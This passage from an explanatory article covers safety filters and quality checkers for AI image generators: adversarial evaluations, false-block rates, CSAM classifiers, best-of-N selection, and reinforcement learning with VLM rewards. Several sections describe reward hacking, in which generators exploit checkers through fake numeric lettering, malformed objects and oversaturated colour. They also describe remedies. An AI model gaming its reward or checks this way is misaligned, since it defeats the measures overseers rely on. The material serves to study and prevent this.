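In the newer evaluation, OpenAI again used adversarial prompts but sorted the results into three outcomes. It compared two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

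Sunburst, the more precise of the two new models, showed unsafe images a third less often than Images 2.0, but there were so few unsafe images that the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts for which one system showed an unsafe image and the other didn't. The rise in safe images and the fall in blocks were significant, so the clearest change is that adversarial prompts more often produced a harmless image.

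The results don't show how good the output check is, because the 21.9% combines blocks from all three checks. When the first check refused a request, there was no image for the output check to catch. The share of safe images also depends on the generator. For sexual content, only 10.4% of the prompts ended in a safe image from Sunburst and 89.1% were blocked, so protection came almost entirely from blocking. For political content, 90.4% ended in a safe image and 9.2% were blocked.

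The evaluation also doesn't show how often the system wrongly blocks ordinary requests, because all the prompts were meant to produce forbidden images.

Results for individual policies are also based on few prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would make Sunburst's rate of 0.52% one image and Images 2.0's rate of 2.07% four. Sunburst showed no unsafe images for extremism, but the figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a system with a true rate of 7% would still have a reasonable chance of showing none in a set that small. OpenAI says that the sample sizes limit precision and that the automated labels may contain errors.

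Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 1.64% of the prompts in this test, and for 0.87% in the test from April. The two evaluations counted outcomes differently and may have used different prompts, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the service had become less safe. Figures from different system cards, even from the same company, can be compared only if the prompts and the grader are the same. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6, the successor from November 2026.

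### False blocks at four billion images a week

Small error rates matter at the volume of a large service. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were creating more than three billion images a week. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, a hypothetical rate, it would stop more than three million good images a week. By November the weekly total was four billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and the same rate would stop four million.

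Most blocked images could be harmless even if the filter is accurate, because unsafe images are rare in ordinary use. Suppose one in 10,000 of the four billion images violates the policy, and the filter catches 87.3% of those, as the image check did in the standard test of Images 2.0:

unsafe images blocked = 400,000 × 0.873 = 349,200

harmless images blocked = 3,999,600,000 × 0.001 ≈ 4,000,000

precision = 349,200 / (349,200 + 4,000,000) ≈ 8%

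The filter would also let about 51,000 unsafe images through. For half of its blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to be below 0.009%. ShieldGemma 2's 80% precision for violence therefore can't be carried over to a public service, where violent images are likely to be far rarer than in a test set.

The published false-block rates are much higher than 0.1%, but they were measured on difficult cases. Even the lowest rate in the Sora 2 test, 0.9%, would wrongly block about 36 million images a week at this volume. The harmless videos in that test came from prompts that testers had collected while probing the limits of the policy, so the filter should make far fewer mistakes with ordinary images such as birthday cards and product photos.

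An operator needs different samples to measure false passes and false blocks. In the example, about one in 79,000 of the images that users receive is unsafe, so people who checked 1,000 of them at random would almost certainly find none. To estimate false passes, the operator can use adversarial prompts, a practical way to collect enough unsafe images. For false blocks, the operator can label a random sample of what the filter blocked in ordinary use. If the filter blocks 0.109% of all images and people judge 92% of the sample harmless, the false-block rate is 0.00109 × 0.92, or about 0.1%. The sample should include requests refused before generation, which a sample of images would miss because they never produce one.

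Adding checks increases the number of false blocks. Three checks that each stop a different 0.1% of harmless requests would together stop 0.3%, or 12 million a week. Having people review every blocked image would take a lot of labor. At ten seconds each, four million images a week would take about 11,000 hours, or nearly 280 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but users would have to wait for their pictures, and strangers would look at them. It's more realistic to have people review an image only when its score is close to the filter's threshold or the user appeals.

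### Finding images of child abuse

The oldest method of filtering child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hash matching, compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. It can't recognise a newly generated image, since no one has recorded its fingerprint yet, so a service also needs a classifier.

In November 2026 OpenAI released such a classifier free to approved organisations, with a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%. That reduces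 both false accusations and the number of images investigators have to look at.

Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal, an early user that hosts generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company that was also an early user, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These rates are not directly comparable, because a company may not ban a user even when a flag is correct, and the share of abusive images probably differs between the services.

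A classifier can also perform much worse for some children than its average suggests. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed these images at 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues add that other developers don't publish such figures, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers are better. They also note that US racial categories don't measure how a person looks, which makes the cause of the gap harder to find.

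Outside researchers can't easily repeat these tests, since possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that holds material from past cases. Most operators choosing a threshold for this category will have only the published error rates for each group as evidence.

### Context, culture and the wording of the policy

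The choice of classifier makes a large difference even for ordinary unsafe content. A 2026 study compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images and found that they agreed with the labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. With 400 images, the margins of error are 3 to 5 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gaps. Agreement alone can still be misleading. If people had judged 70% of the images safe, a filter that never blocked anything would have agreed with them 70% of the time, more often than the weakest classifier did.

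Some of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions. A classifier trained to find pornography will "miss" a bloody wound, and one built to enforce a strict nudity policy will block a classical statue that the raters thought acceptable. The classifier may be applying its rule correctly in both cases. Before calling such a result an error, the operator has to check whether the raters and the classifier were applying the same policy.

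The wording of a policy can also be ambiguous. ShieldGemma 2's violence policy covers "excessive" blood and "gratuitous" violence, which leaves it unclear whether a bloody photograph of surgery breaks the policy. One operator might add an exception for medical images, while another might want to block them on a children's site. Google warns that the model is very sensitive to the policy's phrasing, so even a small change in wording calls for a new test on labelled images.

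Often the image doesn't contain the information that the policy depends on. A picture of a recognisable woman at a party may be allowed only if she agreed to it, and a classifier can't determine that from the pixels. OpenAI acknowledges that some kinds of misuse depend on context and that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content. For Sora 2, it blocked videos of real people except those who had given permission through a feature of the app, so the system could rely on a record of consent instead of guessing from the picture.

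The user's request can supply some of the context that an image lacks. A filter that receives only the image can't distinguish a battlefield drawn for a history lesson from one meant to glorify the killing. The monitor for Images 2.5 is trained to consider the user's intent as well as the policy. OpenAI also says it has moved from matching images against a list of forbidden content towards judging the risk of real harm, so it should block fewer harmless images of sensitive subjects. But people don't always state their purpose truthfully, and a picture made for a lesson can later be shared without the lesson.

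A filter needs cultural knowledge to judge symbols, dress and satire. A swastika on a Hindu wedding invitation is a sign of good fortune, while the same shape on an armband usually refers to the Nazis. Clothing that is ordinary on a beach in one country may count as indecent in another, and a cartoon of a religious figure may be normal satire to some viewers and a serious insult to others. A filter trained on labels from one country will apply that country's standards everywhere. An operator with users in several countries should have people from each country label borderline images, and should report false passes and false blocks separately by country and category. If the error rates differ, a separate threshold or a clearer rule for the affected category will usually help more than making the whole filter stricter.

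## Using the verdict to choose, redo and train

A safety filter uses its verdict only to block an image. An operator can also use a checker's verdicts to choose which of several images a user receives, decide what to change in the next attempt, or train the generator. Each of these uses demands more of the checker than the one before, because more of what users receive depends on what the checker happens to score highly.

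### Choosing among several images

The simplest method is to generate images until one passes. Suppose a generator gets a prompt right 30% of the time, and the checker passes 90% of right images and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 images, the checker passes 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the passed images (27/41) are right. Since 41% of images pass, it takes about 2.4 tries (1/0.41) on average to get one that passes.

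Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, put this in terms of odds:

odds that a passed image is right = odds before the check × (pass rate for right images / pass rate for wrong images)

Here the odds rise from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.43 × 4.5 = 1.93, which again gives a probability of 66%. Allowing more tries can't raise this figure. It only reduces the share of requests for which no image passes, which is 0.59⁴ = 12% with a limit of four tries. Retrying helps least where the generator is weakest. If only 1% of the images for a prompt are right, only 4% of those that pass are right.

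Xu and colleagues tested plain retrying on GenEval's prompts, with a limit of four or five images per request. One checker, a small VLM trained for prompts like GenEval's, passed 81–93% of correct images and 5–15% of incorrect ones. The other, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, passed 93–98% of correct images but also 40–70% of incorrect ones. The table shows the GenEval scores in percent.

| Generator | One image | Retrying with the specialised checker | Images needed on average | Retrying with Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
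|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 66.5 | 81.8 | 2.3 | 72.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 67.8 | 79.9 | 2.1 | 73.1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74.6 | 82.7 | 2.0 | 77.9 |

The specialised checker gained roughly two to three times as much. Raising Qwen's pass mark from 0.8 to 0.999 improved its result for Z-Image-Turbo to 80.3, but required 4.4 images per request. All these tests used GenEval's detector to determine which images were correct, so its errors affect every figure.

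Another common method, called best-of-N, generates a fixed number of images and keeps the one with the highest score. This also selects for the checker's errors, because an image can win either by being good or by being scored too high, and a large overestimate becomes more likely with more images. Suppose quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally from image to image. The best-scoring of 16 images is then 1.25 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 1.77 with a perfect checker. Reaching 1.77 with the noisy checker takes about 100 images.

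If the checker makes a systematic error, generating more images can make the result worse. Suppose one image in 100 has a fault that leads the checker to score it above any correct image. Best-of-4 returns such an image for 4% of requests, best-of-16 for 15% and best-of-100 for 63%. Stopping at the first image that passes reduces this risk, because it doesn't select the highest score. Xu and colleagues found that it also gave better results for the same number of images, since easy prompts needed only one or two.

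### Naming the fault and trying again

A caption or an answer can show what is wrong with an image, and a generator or image editor can use that information. If the prompt asked for three apples and a VLM's answer is that the picture has only two, the next instruction can be to add a third.

*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) builds such a loop from an image generator, an image editor and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After each attempt, Gemini scores the image, writes an instruction for the next one and chooses among four actions: stop, edit the current image, go back to the previous image and edit that, or start again. For the prompt "A mouse hidden by a key", the generator first drew a mouse holding a key, and the loop took three rounds of edits to hide the mouse properly.

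They compared the loop with choosing the best of the same number of independent images, again using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the hardest prompts of the ConceptMix benchmark, the share of entirely correct images rose from 49.6% to 66.5% for Qwen-Image, from 55.4% to 63.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and from 51.3% to 61.9% for GPT-Image-1. These results used two loops run side by side. On the easiest prompts, the share for Qwen-Image rose only from 92.8% to 96.5%.

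Revision has an advantage on long prompts because it can keep the parts that are already right. If a generator gets each of seven details right 80% of the time, independently, all seven are right in only 21% of new images. An editor that starts from an image with six correct details only has to correct the seventh.

A false alarm can do more damage in this loop than in simple selection, because the editor may spoil a correct image. Instructions can also mislead the editor. For "a lively pink flamingo", Gemini's instruction to make the bird more animated produced a cartoon. Gemini then went back to the previous image and gave an instruction to spread the wings instead. In one test, removing the options to go back and to start again lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 67.3%. The choice of VLM had a larger effect, with success rates ranging from 66.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 74.0% for a Pro version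 of Gemini.

A VLM also graded the final images, so the human results are important. Human raters preferred the loop's images 58.7% of the time on 150 prompts. On questions about the details of each image, the grading model agreed with the raters 83.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% agreement among the raters themselves.

Elaborate systems don't always beat plain retrying. GenPilot, which uses several models to rewrite prompts, has a reported GenEval score of 69.6 for FLUX.1-schnell. In Xu and colleagues' test, retrying with the original prompt reached 81.8 with the specialised checker and 72.2 with the general one. On the longer prompts of GenEval 2, however, GEMS, which plans and rewrites prompts, has a reported score of 63.5 with up to five rounds. Xu and colleagues generated five images per prompt with the same generator and let the benchmark's own checker pick the best. This gave the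 highest score possible by choosing among those images, but it was only 48.7. Planning and rewriting therefore probably account for much of the difference, although the two results come from separate studies. Mun and colleagues' program also does more than select images. It checks each requirement separately and edits or redraws the image depending on the results.

Some generators now check their own output. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* lists output verification among the features of the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0. A model that misinterprets a prompt when generating an image may make the same mistake when checking it. BLIP's filter had a similar problem when it shared parameters with the captioner. An operator who relies on a built-in check should test a sample of the accepted images with a separate model or with people.

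### Training on the images that passed

Retrying takes extra computation for every request. Training the generator on images that passed might help it get more prompts right the first time. DreamSync (2023) generates several images for each prompt and scores them with two VLMs, one that answers questions about faithfulness to the prompt and one that rates attractiveness. It keeps the best image for each prompt that passes both tests, trains the generator further on the kept images, and repeats the process with the improved generator.

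To measure how much selection contributes, Xu and colleagues ran a simplified experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They generated four images for each of 2,000 prompts and checked them with GenEval's rules. One copy of the generator trained on the first accepted image for each prompt. Another trained on a random image for each of the same prompts, whether or not it had passed. The GenEval score rose from 67.8 to 73.3 with accepted images and to 72.9 with random ones. The difference is within the margin of error, so most of the gain came from the extra training, not the checker.

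Accepted images often contain little new information. If all four images for a prompt pass, selecting one teaches the generator nothing about the difference between right and wrong images. If none pass, the prompt drops out of the training set, as happened with 19.6% of prompts. The checker's verdict therefore makes a difference only when some images pass and others fail. Xu and colleagues estimated that prompts with one or two accepted images out of four made up 27% of the data but accounted for 77% of the possible gain from selection.

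This doesn't show that DreamSync fails. It also filters for attractiveness and repeats the process, so a later round can succeed on prompts that failed earlier. But anyone who reports a gain from filtered training should compare it with the gain from training on unfiltered images for the same prompts.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses the images that score badly. The checker's score becomes the reward, and training makes high-scoring images more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. DDPO, which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applied this to diffusion generators, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. One of its rewards used captions, and each round of training worked as follows:

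1. The generator makes a batch of images from a set of prompts and records every step.
2. LLaVA describes each finished image.
3. BERTScore compares the description with the prompt, and the result is the reward.
4. Training adjusts the generator so that it becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to high rewards.

This training doesn't need human labels or example pictures, but the generator inherits the faults of both models in the reward. BERTScore is weak at distinguishing left from right, so the generator earns little extra reward for placing objects on the correct side. The generator could also exploit LLaVA's mistakes. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for showing a requested number of animals, the generator learned to draw lettering that loosely resembled the number.

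Flow-GRPO, from 2025, adapts a method for training language models. Its formulas appear in a related paper by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *The Image as Its Own Reward*. The generator makes a group of images for the same prompt, and each image's reward R becomes an advantage A:

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose four apple pictures get rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. For each step that led to an image, training then increases

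min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where r is the probability of the step under the updated generator divided by its probability before the update. The clip function keeps r within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good step has become 20% more likely, making it still more likely brings no further benefit in that round. The kind of generator that Flow-GRPO trains normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the image. Flow-GRPO adds some randomness at each step so that training has different paths to compare.

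Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across prompts, but it can magnify meaningless differences. If the four pictures had scored 0.700, 0.701, 0.701 and 0.702, the advantages would be the same as before, and the generator would learn just as strongly from differences that might be noise in the checker.

Reinforcement learning can produce large gains on the measure used as the reward. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 67.8 on GenEval, and the version trained with Flow-GRPO on a GenEval-style reward scored 93.9. But people didn't always find the images better after such training. In Mao and colleagues' comparisons using Stable Diffusion 3, raters judged image quality to be worse after Flow-GRPO training with PickScore as the reward. They judged both quality and attractiveness to be worse when the reward was how accurately a program could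 read the lettering.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relates such results to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with a better image. Later, training pushes the generator towards kinds of image that were rare in the checker's training data, which the checker scores less reliably.

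Training is riskier than selection because it can turn a rare fault into the generator's normal style, while best-of-N can return only what the generator already produces. In the earlier example, the fault appears in one image in 100, so about 15% of groups of 16 images contain it. In those groups the faulty image gets the highest advantage, so training makes the fault more common. Once it appears in one image in ten, 81% of groups contain it, and it spreads faster.

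### What Janus-Pro learned from four rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues compared the side effects of four rewards on one generator, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. The rewards were HPS, a preference model; GDino, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt; ORM, a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS and GDino together. During training, they also tracked measures that weren't part of the reward.

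Each setting improved its own measure much more than the other measures. Training on HPS produced vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, but it also oversaturated images and misplaced objects more often. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the objects in the centre, and these images were flatter, less varied and less realistic. Training on GDino also raised the ORM score, because both mainly measure whether the right objects are present. It did not improve HPS or two measures of visual quality.

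Malformed objects appeared under all four settings. For "A photo of a cup above a tennis racket", some rackets had impossible shapes. When the prompt asked for a person to the right of a bear, the faults included a human body with a bear's head. Such an image may still contain everything a detector checks for, and its colours may earn it a high preference score.

To test whether existing rewards penalise these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one was malformed. A tie counts as half a correct answer in the accuracy score.

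| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

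Checkers with similar accuracy can have different effects in training. GDino gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, so it would usually neither discourage nor encourage a malformation. HPS nearly always scored one image higher, but its choices were hardly better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score, which rate visual quality, gave the malformed image the higher score more often than chance would explain, so they could encourage such faults.

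ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the image contains unrealistic faults, and its score is

ArtifactReward = P("No") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

A program revised the wording of the model's instruction without changing the model's parameters. It collected the images that the model misjudged, had a language model suggest better instructions, and kept those that best separated clean images from malformed ones. The final instruction names problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

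The 80% may be too high. Hong and colleagues tuned the instruction on a small curated set of images and compared the rewards on another, but their poster doesn't say whether the two sets overlap. If they do, the final wording may suit those particular images better than new ones. The problem is limited because a short instruction can't memorise images as a model's parameters can, but a fair comparison still needs pairs that weren't used in the tuning.

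Hong and colleagues also report that adding ArtifactReward to the training improved results on other benchmarks, including WISE, in which GPT-4o rates the images. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which scored 0.55 for both realism and aesthetics before this training.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
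|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward increased realism in every setting, most of all with HPS. It usually lowered the aesthetic rating, because the colours became less intense. These ratings are weaker evidence about malformed bodies, because GPT-4o missed most malformed people in Burgess and colleagues' tests when it had only a list of faults to look for.

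### Combining rewards

Training on several rewards at once can help, because an image that exploits one reward may score badly on another. This works only if at least one of the rewards penalises the fault. Combining HPS and GDino did not prevent malformed objects, because neither reward reliably detects them.

The goals can also conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. After 400 steps, that score had risen 7.3%, but two measures of human preference had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. Ba and colleagues also object to using one target for every prompt. A plain diagram may never score as highly as a sunset, and if training keeps pushing it towards the same target, the generator may add colour and detail that the user didn't want. Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, based on the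 best combinations of scores among sample images. Even so, the measures seldom all improve together, which an average would hide. Only 48% of the method's images beat the original generator's on two measures at once, and only 17% did on four.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* shows how much the way of combining rewards matters. The researchers trained the generator FLUX.2-dev using a preference model based on about five million human votes, a checklist of questions about the prompt, or both. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the results with the original generator's images. The preference score alone gave a win rate of 50.7%, about the same as no training. The checklist alone gave 36.6%, so a faithfulness check can also be a poor training target. Using both gave 58.9%, but the generator sometimes added objects to make the requested content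 easier to recognise. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in steam, the picture also contained a solid wooden horse.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* addresses this with a further checklist that penalises unwanted additions, applied only when the prompt calls for strict accuracy. This raised the win rate to 64.2%. The researchers then examined 205 failures and found two recurring exploits: unrequested, garbled lettering and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. They built a detector for each and used it as a veto. When a detector finds an exploit, an above-average normalised preference score, such as +1.5, becomes zero, while a below-average score stays as it is. Images that avoid the exploit earn no bonus.

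Using the detectors' verdicts as a veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, much better than the 52.6% from adding them to the reward. Unlike a veto, a bonus for avoiding exploits gives the generator another score to exploit. The veto's overall win rate was no higher than without the detectors, but more of the generator's wins were due to clean lettering and faithfulness. Averaging the parameters of the versions trained with and without detectors gave the best result, 66.0%. A veto covers only exploits that someone has already noticed, so people have to keep looking at the images as training continues.

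### Limiting how far the generator moves

Another remedy is to penalise the generator for becoming too different from its original version. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual goal, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained generator, original generator)

The KL divergence is 0 if both generators produce every image with the same probability, and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches this goal exactly, the new probability of each image is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

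Suppose again that one image in 100 has a fault, and that the checker gives it a reward 0.2 higher than all the others. With β = 0.1, the odds of a faulty image rise by a factor of exp(2) = 7.4, and faulty images make up 7% of the output. With β = 0.05, the factor is exp(4) = 55 and their share is 36%. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would limit an equally rewarded improvement by the same amount. Mao and colleagues note that the penalty reduces reward hacking but also lowers performance. The penalty is most useful when the operator doesn't yet know what the checker gets wrong.

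### Rewards that keep learning, and rewards that compare

A generator trained against a fixed checker can eventually learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Mao and colleagues instead update the checker during training. They collect good reference images for each prompt and compare their average reward with that of the generated images. If the generated images start to score higher, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the checker to tell the two apart. An exploit such as oversaturated colour then stops raising the reward, because the references don't have it.

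They also replaced the preference model with DINO, an image encoder that captures an image's structure as well as its content. People found images from the generator trained with this reward more attractive than the original generator's in 72.4% of comparisons. The method's weakness is its dependence on the references, which Mao and colleagues made with another generator, Qwen-Image. A fault that is common in Qwen-Image's pictures would therefore count as a sign of quality.

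Pairwise rewards compare images instead of scoring each one separately. An image's reward can be the share of the other images in its group that it beats, so a tiny difference in score isn't treated as a large advantage just because the whole group scored alike. The judge's biases remain, though. VLM judges are often biased toward one of two equally good images, and if that is always the brighter one, training will still make the images brighter. Pairwise rewards also take a lot of computation, since a group of 16 images contains 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

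Comparing a picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt takes fewer resources. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses this comparison to detect drift towards photographic realism. A single picture may not show whether a drawing has become too realistic, but the change is easier to judge next to the original version.

### Keeping one checker out of training

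All these remedies need a final test with a checker that wasn't used in training. The training reward can't provide that test, because both real progress and reward hacking would raise it. In the experiments with FLUX.2-dev, the preference score kept rising after image quality had begun to fall.

A second VLM is a useful first test, but one may not be enough. After training with PickScore alone, the generator had a win rate against its original version of 46.1% according to Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.7% according to GPT-5.4, so whether training appeared to help depended on the judge. The final checker should also play no part in choosing which version to release. The researchers compared five versions from each training run and reported the one with the highest win rate on the same 1,000 prompts. This selection is another use of best-of-N, and it slightly favours versions that the judge overrates.

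The best evidence that the combined rewards worked comes from blind public votes on LMArena, where the trained FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points over the original. By the Elo formula, this corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The win rate estimated with two VLM judges had been between 57% and 66%, depending on the judge and the preference model used in training. An operator without a public voting site can have people make 400 blind comparisons on new prompts. The margin of error is then about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from no improvement.
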